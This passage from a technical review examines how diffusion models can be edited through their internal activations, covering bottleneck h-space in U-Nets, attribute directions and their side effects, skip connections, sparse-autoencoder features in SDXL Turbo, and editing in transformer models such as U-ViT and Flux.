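The directions Haas and colleagues found open and close the eyes or mouth and raise the eyebrows. Each direction comes from a single image at a single timestep, but they apply it at all timesteps, and it produces a similar change in other faces at the same strength. This evidence, which again consists of pictures, supports two of Asyrp's properties, homogeneity and stability across timesteps, using a method that wasn't designed to produce either.

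The third method needs labels. An existing classifier scores generated faces for 40 attributes, and a second network estimates the pose of the head. Haas and colleagues take the n highest-scoring and the n lowest-scoring images for an attribute and subtract:

v = (1/n) · Σ (q_i⁺ − q_i⁻)

Here q_i⁺ and q_i⁻ are the bottleneck activations of an image with the attribute and one without it. The resulting direction does not depend on the image to be edited, so it is a steering vector in the strict sense, except that it has a separate part for each timestep. Haas and colleagues also used real photographs of 100 people, each with a neutral face and a strong expression, to compute directions for expressions such as happiness and surprise, which they then applied to generated faces.

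The two spaces can be compared directly by using the same formula with the starting noise x_T in place of the activations. As n grows, chance differences between the two groups average out, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Finding a smile direction took only a few labelled examples in h-space but more than 200 for x_T, so a smile is a much larger part of the difference between two faces at the bottleneck than in the starting noise. This is good evidence that the network gathers such information in the middle. However, the comparison covers only one attribute and leaves out the other layers of the U-Net, which might work as well as the bottleneck.

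Haas and colleagues also tested their labelled directions on repeated sets of 100 random images. Each direction increased, on average, the attribute it was labelled with, but most also changed other attributes.

### Random directions of the same length

Kwon and colleagues and Haas and colleagues both tried random directions, with results that seem to disagree.

Kwon and colleagues added random arrays to h-space with the same magnitude as the smile array, and the faces changed only a little and stayed realistic. At three times that magnitude, the faces changed in various ways but still looked real. Adding random arrays of matching magnitude to the predicted noise instead ruined the picture. They support this comparison with a graph of image degradation against noise strength in the two spaces, which is one of the few measurements in their tests of h-space.

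As a control, Haas and colleagues scaled random directions to the same length as the first two principal components, which change pose and gender. The random directions made only minor changes to the image, and increasing their length soon degraded it badly. Zhang and colleagues left random directions out of their evaluation because of the same problem, saying that the samples would no longer resemble the training data.

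The two findings are compatible if the pushes had different lengths. A smile changes a face less than a turn of the head does, so three times the smile array may still be short compared with the pose component. Kwon and colleagues also apply quality boosting, which could hide mild damage. H-space evidently tolerates random pushes up to some length, but the papers don't report that length in common units.

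The control shows that direction matters. Two random directions in a space of 32,768 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical overlap of 1/√32,768, or about 0.6 percent. A random push therefore contains almost none of the pose direction and doesn't turn the head. However, the control is easy to beat on image quality, because principal components are the directions in which real activations vary most, while a random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. A random push of the same length therefore moves the activations much further from their normal range. Random vectors with the same spread as real activations would make a fairer comparison.

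### Swapping whole activations

If the bottleneck determines an image's content, swapping the bottleneck activations of two images should swap their content. Haas and colleagues tested this on two generated faces. They swapped only the bottleneck activations, at every timestep, and kept the starting noise and all later random terms fixed. High-level features such as gender switched between the images, but each image kept its background.

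Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, did the same with real photographs and got a similar division. The person came from the image that supplied the bottleneck activations, and the colours and background came from the other image, but the results were badly distorted. Adding the second image's activations to the first's, instead of replacing them, caused much less distortion.

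Jeong and colleagues looked for the cause in the long skip connections, which still carried activations from the first image. They measured the overall size of the bottleneck activations, |h|, and of the skip-connection activations that join them at the next layer, |g|. Across images, the correlation between |h| and |g| is above roughly 0.3 and strongly positive in the early steps. When they paired one image's |h| with another's |g|, the correlation fell to about zero. Swapping the bottleneck activations therefore gives the later layers a combination of sizes they rarely receive.

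Their remedy keeps the size of the bottleneck activations unchanged. They rescale the new content to the length of h_t and then move from one to the other along an arc, by spherical interpolation:

h̃_t = [sin((1 − γ)Ω) / sin Ω] · h_t + [sin(γΩ) / sin Ω] · c_t

In this formula, c_t is the rescaled content, Ω is the angle between c_t and h_t, and γ sets how much of the content to use. If c_t and h_t are perpendicular and have length 1, their sum has length 1.41 and their average has length 0.71, but the point halfway along the arc between them has length 1. Pictures made with this formula have fewer artifacts and keep more of the injected content.

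The skip connections still carry the old image, so Jeong and colleagues add a second correction called latent calibration. They adjust the noisy image x_t so that the unmodified network, run on the adjusted image, predicts nearly the same clean picture as the network with injected content. The bottleneck and the skip connections then receive consistent information.

These experiments are stronger evidence than any single attribute edit that the bottleneck controls the main content of a picture, but they also show that it doesn't do so alone. A small Δh_t barely changes the relation between the bottleneck and the skip connections, which may be why attribute edits work but replacing h_t completely damages the picture.

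### A search by guessing game

Zhang and colleagues devised a search that needs neither labels nor text, and tested the results on people. They start with K unknown directions (256 for faces). At each training step they pick one direction and one strength at random and generate two pictures from the same noise, one with the shift and one without. A second network, the reconstructor, predicts the direction and strength from the two pictures. Training improves the directions and the reconstructor together, so the directions become easy to tell apart.

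Shifts can be easy to recognise without being meaningful. In a trial on handwritten digits, for example, they turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell shifted pictures from unshifted ones, and trained the shifts to fool it.

The reconstructor identified the correct direction for 93 percent of face pairs, compared with 0.4 percent expected from guessing, and for 77 to 87 percent of pairs from the other datasets. This shows that the directions have distinct effects, but not that people can interpret them. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked 16 people with a background in computer vision to judge the directions, with two people judging each one. They saw each direction applied to eight images, each shown as a series of nine strengths from strongly negative to strongly positive. A direction passed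 only if the change was smooth in every series, the same on all eight images, and easy to interpret. On average, 52 percent of the judgements were passes for handwritten digits, 36 percent for anime faces, 31 percent for dogs and 28 percent for photographs of faces.

Twenty-eight percent is still about 70 of the 256 directions. Zhang and colleagues deliberately asked for more directions than they expected to find, and many of the rest mix several attributes. No other test of homogeneity at the bottleneck counts both successes and failures so directly. This test's one weakness is that the network producing the shifts takes h_t as input, as Asyrp's does, so the judges were not assessing fixed vectors.

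Image quality hardly changed. The FID worsened slightly for faces, from 15.79 to 16.70, and for anime, from 8.96 to 9.21, and it improved for dogs, from 13.24 to 12.65. These results show that many directions in h-space do little harm to image quality, but they don't show that most do, because the shifts had been trained with a discriminator to look realistic.

### Recent uses of U-Net activations

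Recent work applies the same kind of edit to practical tasks and measures the results more extensively. *FLUID* (Park, Shaheryar and colleagues, 2025) uses h-space to hide people's identities. For each photograph, it optimises a Δh that makes a face-recognition network treat the face as a different person's, while other terms in the loss preserve 40 facial attributes and the area outside the face. It measures the change in identity with three recognition networks not used in the optimisation, on a scale where 0 means the same identity.

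On celebrity photographs, the edits and the competing method Diffprivate both scored 0.845, but the edits left the perceived gender unchanged in 88 percent of cases, compared with 75 percent for Diffprivate. Park and colleagues then selected high-quality images and showed them to 25 students, who identified 38 percent of the *FLUID* images as altered, the lowest share for any method.

Park and colleagues also compared adding Δh in a straight line with moving along an arc that keeps the length of the activations fixed, much as Jeong and colleagues do. The straight line changed identity more (0.845 against 0.802), while the arc produced fewer artifacts and preserved gender slightly better. Making the straight-line edit ten times stronger raised the identity score from 0.589 to 0.820 and lowered gender preservation from 92 to 88 percent. Park and colleagues optimised a new direction for each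 strength, so this comparison doesn't test linearity. Each photograph also gets its own Δh, so the method doesn't test homogeneity.

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, use one fixed vector for all images. They add noise to labelled images, record the U-Net's activations, and train a classifier to separate one class from the rest. The steering vector combines the few directions to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. During generation, they add this vector to the activations at one layer, scaled to the size of those activations. In the noisiest steps, they also push the predicted clean image toward the class, using average statistics of the training images.

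They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a model that had never received class labels. According to a separate classifier, 96.6 percent of the generated pictures belonged to the intended class. The steering vector alone reached 94.8 percent. Among earlier methods that also leave the diffusion model unchanged, guidance by a classifier trained on noisy pictures reached 86.0 percent, and the best method using a ready-made classifier reached 77.1 percent. The test measures homogeneity on a far larger scale than the pictures of smiling faces.

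However, Wang and colleagues usually add their vector just before the bottleneck. When they compared layers on CIFAR-10, the last block before the bottleneck gave 97.9 percent, a block after it gave 95.4 percent, and the bottleneck itself gave only 47.4 percent. They suggest this is because the bottleneck's 4×4 grid leaves little room for spatial detail and the skip connections carry unedited activations past it. An edit one block earlier also enters the skip connection.

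Kwon and colleagues had found the bottleneck the easiest layer to edit, so the two comparisons gave different results. Grid size may explain the difference, since the bottleneck and its neighbours in the face model all have 8×8 grids, the same size as the two successful blocks in the CIFAR-10 model. The tasks also differ, because turning a frog into a truck means redrawing its whole outline, while adding a smile doesn't. Whichever explanation is right, a fixed vector can work outside the network's narrowest layer.

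Wang and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare directions from different noise levels. Directions from low noise matched those from intermediate noise fairly well but those from high noise poorly. Steering only in the second half of the run gave 90.2 percent accuracy, compared with 24.2 percent for steering only in the first half. Asyrp, by contrast, edits a smile in roughly the first half. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues took their vector from pictures with little noise, while Kwon and colleagues optimised Asyrp's vector for the early steps. Together they suggest that a single vector works over a range of noise levels but not over the entire run.

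For faces, Wang and colleagues combined the signals for two attributes. The pictures matched both the requested gender and age 96.0 percent of the time, and both the requested gender and hair colour 83.3 percent of the time. Requests for blond men, who make up only 1 percent of the training photographs, succeeded 68.4 percent of the time. Image quality was worse than with the earlier methods on both tasks.

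### Which properties rest on measurement

Homogeneity has the best support. For the bottleneck itself, Haas and colleagues measured the effects of fixed vectors with CLIP, and Zhang and colleagues collected human judgements of shifts that could vary with the image. Preserved quality has also been measured, though mainly for directions trained with a discriminator to look realistic. The closest thing to a measurement of proportional strength is Zhang and colleagues' human judgements, which required the change to be smooth but not proportional.

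The evidence that h-space directions are stable across timesteps consists of selected pictures of edited faces, plus distance and similarity measurements that show where the stability fails. The only evidence that edits can be combined at the bottleneck is pictures. The success rates for pairs of attributes come from a method that usually edits the layer before the bottleneck. Comparing directions with random ones of the same length is the best check that an edit's effect comes from its direction and not just its size, but that comparison was also shown on just a few example faces.

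## Where does the bottleneck fall short as a semantic space?

Most of the evidence for h-space comes from U-Nets that generate one kind of image, usually a centred photograph of a face. Even in those models, the bottleneck encodes only part of the image, and many editing directions have side effects. Good directions are harder to find in models that generate more varied subjects. In large text-to-image U-Nets, the bottleneck can still be edited, but it may not be the most influential layer.

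### What the bottleneck leaves out

When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two face images, each image kept its original background. The long skip connections carry details of the noisy image around the bottleneck, so editing the bottleneck can't directly change them.

Kwon and colleagues report a similar limitation of Asyrp, which seldom changes the overall style or the objects around the main subject. They found that DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole network, was better at restyling an entire image. Asyrp did turn photographs into Pixar characters and Modigliani portraits, but these edits needed longer editing intervals, ending at t = 446 and t = 403 respectively, compared with t = 513 for the smile edit.

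The skip connections can carry much of an image. In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) edit images through just two skip connections in Stable Diffusion's U-Net. In their examples, a painted bird becomes a sparrow or an eagle while the scene stays the same, and a picture of foxes becomes a picture of three white robots.

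Schaerf describes a test of every layer. It generates two images in parallel and, at every step, copies one layer's activations from the first image into the second. No single layer determined the whole image. Some governed its structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface details.

These layers were in different places in different models. The most influential ones were late in the downsampling half of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and early upsampling half of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and entirely in the upsampling half of Kandinsky. A U-Net's shape therefore doesn't determine where it represents the content of an image, and the results for face models may not carry over to other U-Nets.

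### Directions with side effects

Haas and colleagues measured entanglement for five of the directions they had computed from labelled faces. They edited 100 random faces along each direction and repeated the experiment ten times. They used CLIP as the classifier, with comparisons such as "A person wearing glasses" against "A person". The table gives the average change in CLIP's score for the intended attribute and for whichever of the other four changed most, before and after a correction called projection.

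| Direction | Intended change, raw | Largest side effect, raw | Intended change, projected | Largest side effect, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | gender, 0.31 | 0.24 | glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | age, 0.68 | 0.38 | hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74 | gender, 0.66 | 0.59 | glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66 | age, 0.58 | 0.39 | smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41 | gender, 0.66 | 0.44 | smile, 0.13 |

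Of the raw directions, only those for age and gender changed their own attribute more than any other. The raw glasses direction changed age by 0.68 and gender by 0.66, about twice its effect on glasses. Haas and colleagues point to correlations in the training photographs. If people with glasses tend to be older, the average difference between faces with and without glasses also includes a difference in age. The gender score changed by 0.66 under four directions, which suggests that it had reached its maximum and that the side effects on gender could be larger than the table shows.

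The correction removes from one direction the part that points along another. For a direction v₁ and an unwanted direction v₂, it computes

v₁⊥₂ = v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²) · v₂

To remove several directions at once, Haas and colleagues make them the columns of a matrix V and compute

v = [I − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ] v₀

where v₀ is the original direction and I is the identity matrix. After this correction, every direction affected its own attribute most. The side effects of the glasses direction fell from 0.68 to 0.13 for age and from 0.66 to 0.07 for gender.

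Other problems remained or got worse. The glasses direction's effect on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36, which was nearly as large as its effect on glasses. The age direction still changed the glasses score by 0.38, down from 0.40. The gender direction lost two fifths of its intended effect.

Making two arrays perpendicular by projection doesn't make their effects independent. Suppose the bottleneck had only two numbers, one controlling glasses and the other controlling age. Because the two attributes are correlated in the photographs, the estimated directions might be (1, 1) for glasses and (0.5, 1) for age. Projecting the age direction out of the glasses direction gives (0.4, −0.2), which adds glasses but also makes the person look younger. The correct direction is (1, 0), which the projection can't produce because (1, 0) isn't perpendicular to the estimated age direction.

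Errors of this kind could explain the rise in the hat score. The projection also removes only labeled attributes. Part of the remaining overlap may come from CLIP. If CLIP associates old faces with glasses, an edit that only adds wrinkles will raise the glasses score.

### Faces are an easy case

Both unsupervised methods that Haas and colleagues tried gave directions that were harder to interpret in models trained on churches and bedrooms than in models trained on faces. They note that the face photographs are aligned, while the church and bedroom pictures share less structure.

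Alignment probably matters because an editing direction is an array with a separate set of numbers for each position on the 8×8 grid. In aligned photographs, the mouth is always in about the same grid cells, so one array can change it in every picture. A church tower can be anywhere in the frame, so an array that reshapes the tower in one picture may affect only sky in another.

Models of churches do have usable directions, though. Kwon and colleagues used text to find arrays that turn churches into temples, Gothic churches or department stores, and arrays averaged over 20 images had much the same effect as the individual ones. PCA can find directions that have no simple name. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human judges accepted a slightly larger share of directions for dogs than for photographs of faces, so the advantage of faces depends partly on the search method.

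Kwon and colleagues also tried Asyrp on a model trained on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of objects. The edits worked, but the space wasn't divided by class. A single orange, a group of oranges and a cut orange had different bottleneck activations, so a single direction toward "orange" may not exist.

### The bottleneck in Stable Diffusion

Kwon and colleagues left h-space in Stable Diffusion as an open question because Stable Diffusion's structure differs from that of the models they had studied. One difference is that the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is five times as large as the U-Net's input, whereas in the face model it is one sixth as large. Stable Diffusion's U-Net takes in a compressed image of 64×64×4, or 16,384 numbers. Its bottleneck has a smaller grid, 8×8, but 1,280 channels, which makes 81,920 numbers.

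The prompt can also reach later layers without passing through the bottleneck. It enters through cross-attention layers throughout both halves of the network, where each image position takes in information from the text tokens. After an edit at the bottleneck, later layers still receive the original prompt.

Fixed vectors at the bottleneck work in this model all the same. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, find them without CLIP or human labels. To learn "female", they generate 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a woman", add noise to them, and have the frozen model denoise them with the prompt "a photo of a person". The only thing they train is a vector c, which they add to the bottleneck activations:

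c* = argmin over c of Σ ‖n − ε(x_t⁺, t, y⁻, c)‖²

Here x_t⁺ is the noisy picture of a woman, n is the noise in it, and y⁻ is the prompt with no mention of her gender. The vector can lower the error only by supplying what the prompt leaves out. Li and colleagues learn one vector per concept and use it at every timestep.

They tested the gender vectors on 36 professions, adding either the male or the female vector to each image with equal probability. The deviation ratio measures imbalance, from 0 for an even split to 1 when all images show one group. For gender, a ratio of 0.68 means an 84 to 16 split. The table compares the unedited model, the vectors, and UCE, an earlier method that must correct each profession separately.

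| Prompts | Unedited | UCE | Bottleneck vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, e.g. "a portrait of a doctor" | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" added | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" added | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Li and colleagues learned the vectors only from prompts about a "person", so these results are good evidence of homogeneity across prompts. But the vectors don't always work. The measured gender ratio averaged 0.17, while chance alone would give about 0.07 with 150 images per profession, even if every vector succeeded. For secretaries, the ratio fell only from 0.64 to 0.36. The measure could also miss some failures, because the split would still be even if both vectors failed equally often.

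Li and colleagues also used bottleneck vectors to suppress sexual and violent content. On a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the share of such images fell from 41 to 27 percent. Image quality dropped slightly, with the FID rising from 14.09 to 15.98.

Li and colleagues had difficulty learning a single vector for "safety", so they learned separate vectors for narrower concepts and added two of them. They also found that learning "sexual" and subtracting it was less effective than learning "anti-sexual" directly. This suggests that not every concept can be reversed by changing a vector's sign, as smile directions can.

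In *Decoding Diffusion*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) compared a text-to-image model's bottleneck activations under different prompts. The activations varied so much between timesteps that the researchers switched to a faster version of the model that predicts the clean image directly, and recorded only its first step. They also compared only prompts run from the same starting noise.

For ten professions, they measured how far the activations moved when they removed the gender words from a description of a man or a woman. For pilots, the female description was 0.047 farther from the neutral one in cosine distance than the male description was, and only 1.7 percent of the images from neutral prompts showed women. For teachers, the two distances were almost equal, and 58 percent of the images showed women. Across the ten professions, the correlation between the difference in distance and the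 percentage of women was about −0.86.

The bottleneck therefore contains information about gender that the prompt doesn't state. The correlation doesn't show that the bottleneck causes the gender shown in the image, because changing the prompt affects every cross-attention layer. Zeng and colleagues also tested causation by grouping the activations for captions of food and adding group averages back into the model. Adding one average produced square plates, bread or pots, and adding two produced a square pot. They show one example of each.

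These two studies show that fixed vectors at the bottleneck can edit images in text-conditioned U-Nets. Neither compares the bottleneck with other layers, so they don't show whether it is the best place to make these edits.

### Comparing blocks in SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, compared the bottleneck with other parts of SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that generates an image in one to four steps. Eleven of its blocks take in the prompt through cross-attention, and the researchers chose the four they had found to affect the image most: one in the shrinking half (down.2.1), one in the bottleneck (mid.0), and two in the growing half (up.0.0 and up.0.1).

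They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each block, using images generated from 1.5 million prompts. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features:

ΔD ≈ Σ s_i · f_i

ΔD is the update that the block adds to its input at one grid position. The f_i are 5,120 learned feature vectors, and nearly all of their coefficients s_i are zero. The hope is that each feature has one recognisable meaning. Adding or subtracting f_i at chosen positions then edits part of the image.

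To compare the blocks, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with "bunny" in place of "pig". A separate network located the animal in each image. They ranked the features from all four blocks by how much more active they were in one animal than in the other. They then transferred the top features from one image to the other and counted how many came from each block.

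Two blocks in the U-Net's upsampling half supplied the most features. Block up.0.1 supplied the most for changes of colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplied the most for the other edits, such as changing an object or its pose. Surkov and colleagues conclude that mid.0, at the bottleneck, has little causal effect on the image. They tentatively suggest that it represents "low-level semantics", but say its role is the least clear of the four. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts from diffusion models, describes the four blocks in the same terms.

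This comparison is the strongest evidence against the bottleneck as the main editing space of a large U-Net, but it has weaknesses. It counts how many features the ranking selected from each block, not how much editing that block alone changes the picture. Block down.2.1 also scored low, although its features had strong effects when the researchers tried them by hand. The paired prompts describe similar scenes, so a block that controls composition has little to change.

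The SAE for mid.0 was also trained only on the update that block adds, not on the whole activation at the bottleneck. Information already computed in the downsampling half would pass through the middle without appearing in that update. This may explain why Schaerf, who copied whole activations, found the bottleneck to be among SDXL's most influential layers. A direct test would add vectors learned from whole activations at each layer and measure the resulting edits.

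The middle of SDXL Turbo is also less distinctive than the bottleneck of the face model. All four blocks in the comparison work on a 16×16 grid with 1,280 channels, so mid.0 is no narrower than the others. If a layer is easy to edit because its grid is small, the neighbouring blocks should be about as easy to edit as mid.0.

### Is h-space curved?

Two papers from 2026 still edit at the bottleneck but object to adding an array, which moves the activations in a straight line. They argue that realistic activations lie on a curved surface, so a straight step leaves the surface and damages the picture.

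Adhikarla and Davison (2026), in *RemEdit*, move along a geodesic, the straightest possible path on a curved surface. If γ(s) is the position after a fraction s of the path, its coordinates satisfy

d²γᵏ/ds² + Σ Γᵏ_ij · (dγⁱ/ds) · (dγʲ/ds) = 0

The coefficients Γ describe how the path bends; if they are all zero, it is straight. One network predicts these coefficients, another layer sets the starting direction, and a numerical solver follows the path to its end. A second technique, dual-SLERP, then blends the edited and original versions along arcs, once at the bottleneck and once in the predicted clean image.

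| Method | Directional CLIP similarity | Segmentation consistency | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight offset | 0.190 | 87.9% | 1.82 |
| Geodesic | 0.196 | 89.5% | 2.76 |
| Linear blending | 0.188 | 86.7% | 2.74 |
| Geodesic with dual-SLERP | 0.198 | 92.4% | 2.89 |

The geodesic alone improves the scores by 0.006 and 1.6 percentage points, and Adhikarla and Davison give no error bars. The geodesic version also uses a larger editing network. The student reproduction of Asyrp had already improved image quality by adding transformer blocks to the editing network, without any geometry. A fair test would compare the geodesic with an equally powerful network that outputs a straight offset.

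Sun and colleagues use a simpler shape. They scale the bottleneck activations to length 1, which places them on a sphere, and move along its surface:

p̃ = cos(‖ξ‖) · p + sin(‖ξ‖) · ξ/‖ξ‖

Here p is the scaled activation and ξ is the edit, which is perpendicular to p. After the edit, they restore the activation's original length. They apply this model locally and don't claim that h-space as a whole is a sphere.

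The complete method, GeoNaviDiff, improves on Asyrp's FID, from 53.9 to 26.8 on faces, from 20.9 to 13.7 on animals and from 28.5 to 18.9 on cars. But much else differs between the two methods. GeoNaviDiff takes its edits from StyleGAN, an older kind of image generator with well-separated controls. It also computes each edit from the unedited image to stop errors from building up, and adjusts the noisy image to match the edited bottleneck. Sun and colleagues also add the components one at a time, and in their example pictures the spherical step seems to help preserve identity.

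These gains are only weak evidence against linearity in the sense that Kwon and colleagues tested, where a larger multiple of an array gives more of the attribute. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. If an array is perpendicular to the activation and a tenth as long, adding it changes the activation's length by only 0.5 percent, so small edits should come out almost the same along a straight line or an arc. Curvature matters more for strong edits. In Park and colleagues' experiments on hiding identities, following the arc reduced artifacts but also weakened the edit.

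The curved methods are a greater challenge to homogeneity. An array perpendicular to one image's activations is generally not perpendicular to another's, so Sun and colleagues compute a new ξ for each image and timestep. Yet Li and colleagues used one unmodified vector to change the gender of people pictured in dozens of professions. A fixed vector is often enough to produce the attribute, though tailoring the edit to each image may improve its quality.

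## Does the middle of a transformer do the bottleneck's job?

The obvious place to look for h-space in a transformer is halfway through the network, where a U-Net has its bottleneck. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching*, got poor results, and edited the network's input instead. This is the most direct test of the idea, but they used only one, unusual transformer, and it is unclear why the approach failed. Other researchers have since searched Flux and similar models for the blocks that matter most by removing blocks, changing their inputs or steering their outputs.

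### Editing the middle of U-ViT

Like a U-Net, U-ViT has long skip connections from its shallow blocks to its deep ones, but its grid stays the same size throughout. Hu and colleagues trained a 20-block version to generate 256×256 photographs of celebrities. As in a DiT, an autoencoder first compresses each picture to a 32×32×4 latent, which the network cuts into 2×2 patches. The network processes 256 image tokens, one per patch, plus one token for the timestep, and each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers. Time t runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the clean image.

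To find an editing direction, they took photographs with and without an attribute, ran the model backwards on each to get its noisy versions, and subtracted the averages:

s_t = (1/n) · Σ [u(x⁺_{i,t}) − u(x⁻_{i,t})]

Here x⁺_{i,t} is a photograph with the attribute and x⁻_{i,t} is one without it, both at noise level t. The function u(·) gives the activations at the chosen layer. The result, s_t, is one array per timestep, the same for every image, as with the labelled directions of Haas and colleagues in h-space. The edit adds w · s_t to the activations, with a strength w between about −2 and 2.

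This approach didn't give a usable editing space in the middle layer. Some edits made changes unrelated to the source image, and others produced poor images. Hu and colleagues describe these failures but give no example images or scores, so it's hard to judge how often the edits failed or whether weaker ones would have worked.

They found that the best place to edit was the start of the network, before it cuts the latent into patches. They call this space u-space, and it has 4×32×32, or 4,096, numbers. In their example pictures, edits there add a smile or make a face look male, in both real and generated photographs. When they applied directions for "smile", "young" and "male" one after another to the same face, all three attributes appeared. They also show a failure caused by entanglement, where adding "male" to a picture of a man can give him a hat.

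The timing of the edits mattered a great deal. In a run of 100 steps, editing only the first 5 or 10 had too little effect, editing the first 30 to 50 worked consistently, and editing all 100 lost the original picture. Spreading the edits over the whole run worked much less well, and even 20 edits, one at every fifth step, didn't readily produce the attribute. Hu and colleagues settled on editing from t = 0 to t = 0.5. Kwon and colleagues had also edited smiles in about the first half of the run, so the advantage of early edits isn't specific to U-Nets.

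The arrays also seem to change smoothly over time. Some solvers choose their own step sizes and may need an array for a time at which none was stored, so Hu and colleagues interpolated between the two nearest arrays. The edits were close to those from a fixed 100-step run, but the error was large when they had stored arrays for only about 10 timesteps.

### U-space is the noisy image

U-space comes before the transformer's first layer, so it is the noisy latent. Every latent diffusion model has one, whether it uses a transformer or a U-Net, and it contains nothing the network has computed at that step. Successful edits in u-space are therefore little evidence about how a transformer organises its activations.

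U-space is closely related to the space of starting noise, which researchers had already tried in U-Nets. The latent at t = 0 is that noise, and Haas and colleagues found a smile direction much harder to estimate there than in h-space. U-space should be easier to edit because it also includes later times. At t = 0.5, where the editing interval ends, the latent is an equal mixture of noise and image, so the average difference between smiling and unsmiling faces contains a faint, compressed picture of a smile.

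Adding that picture works if every face has its mouth in the same place. Hu and colleagues tested u-space mainly on CelebA-HQ, a collection of aligned face photographs. If the subject can be anywhere in the frame, such an average would probably be blurry.

Hu and colleagues also ran PCA on 10,000 u-space latents and looked at the first four components. The same component changed different things in different faces, so PCA fails the homogeneity test in u-space, though it largely passed in h-space. They suggest that this is because U-ViT has no spatial compression.

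U-ViT can't be the cause, however, because the principal components of u-space hardly depend on the network. If x_1 is the clean latent and the noise is independent of it, the covariance of the noisy latents is

Cov(x_t) = t² · Cov(x_1) + (1 − t)² · I

where I is the identity matrix. The noise adds the same variance in every direction, so it doesn't alter which directions vary most. These are the principal components of the clean latents, which depend only on the photographs and the autoencoder. The same holds for latents that come from running the model backwards, provided the model has learned the distribution of images well. The contrast between the two PCA results is therefore between a network's input and its middle, and PCA on a U-Net's input would probably fail in the same way.

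### Why did the middle fail?

In the main text, Hu and colleagues attribute the middle layer's failure to the lack of spatial compression. In the appendix, they attribute it to the layer's size. The layer has 263,168 numbers (257×1,024), about 64 times as many as u-space, and they found this too many to give stable directions.

Size can't be a sufficient explanation, because an equally large layer gives exactly the same edits as u-space. Before the first block, the network turns each patch of 16 numbers into a token of 1,024 numbers with a linear map A and a constant b. If s_t is the direction in u-space, the same averaging procedure applied to the tokens gives A · s_t. Adding it to the tokens gives

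(A · x_t + b) + w · A · s_t = A · (x_t + w · s_t) + b

which is what the network would compute from a latent edited in u-space. The direction has 64 times as many numbers, but the edit is identical.

A large layer makes the average unreliable only if much of its content varies for reasons unrelated to the attribute, which may well be true after ten blocks of processing. One remedy would be to average the direction over all tokens, leaving 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as in u-space. Hu and colleagues don't report trying this, although later editing methods for Flux use vectors shared by all tokens.

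The compression explanation is more plausible, but results from U-Nets limit what it can mean. Stable Diffusion 1.4's bottleneck has five times as many numbers as its input, yet the fixed vectors of Li, Shen and colleagues still work there. If narrowness matters, the coarse grid must be what helps, rather than a small total number of values. U-ViT's middle has a 16×16 grid of tokens, compared with 8×8 in the face U-Net. A 16×16 grid doesn't rule out editing, since Surkov and colleagues edited SDXL Turbo in blocks with grids of that size, though they chose the positions for each edit.

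U-ViT's long skip connections are a third possible cause. They carry unedited activations past the middle, so the deep blocks receive both the edited and the original version of the picture. The face U-Net's bottleneck can be edited even though that network has skip connections too, but its bottleneck has a coarser grid than the layers where those connections start, which encourages the network to use the two for different information. In U-ViT, the activations on the skip connections have the same shape as those in the middle, so the deep blocks could get almost anything they need from them. If this is why the edits failed, the result doesn't apply to a plain DiT or to Flux, which have no long skip connections.

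One could separate these causes by repeating the test in other transformers trained on the same faces. The Hourglass Diffusion Transformer and U-DiT both shrink their token grid toward the middle and enlarge it again afterwards, and both have long skip connections. If the middle of one of these gave good directions and the middle of U-ViT didn't, compression would be the likely reason. A plain DiT has neither compression nor long skip connections, so good directions from its middle would suggest that the skip connections are the problem in U-ViT. Each comparison should also include directions averaged over tokens, to check whether the size of the array matters.

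### Removing one block at a time

Without a narrow layer to aim for, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, looked for the important blocks of Flux by experiment. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so one can remove a block by leaving out what it adds. They generated pictures from 64 prompts with the complete model, then generated them again from the same noise with one block missing, and repeated this for all 57 blocks. The importance of block ℓ, which they call its vitality, is

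vitality(ℓ) = 1 − (1/k) · Σ d(M_full(s, p), M_−ℓ(s, p))

where M_full and M_−ℓ are the pictures made with and without the block, s is the random seed, p is the prompt, k is the number of pictures, and d is their similarity according to DINOv2, an image-recognition network.

Removing most blocks, such as block 5 or block 52, changed the image only slightly. But removing block 0 left pure noise, removing block 18 changed the layout and the subject's identity, and removing block 56 changed textures and fine details. Avrahami and colleagues list the ten most important blocks as 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56.

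Only two of these ten blocks, 25 and 28, are in the middle third of the network (blocks 19 to 37). About three would be expected there if the ten were scattered at random, and most would be there if importance were concentrated at mid-depth. The other eight are near the start of the network, near its end, or just before the change from joint blocks to single-stream blocks.

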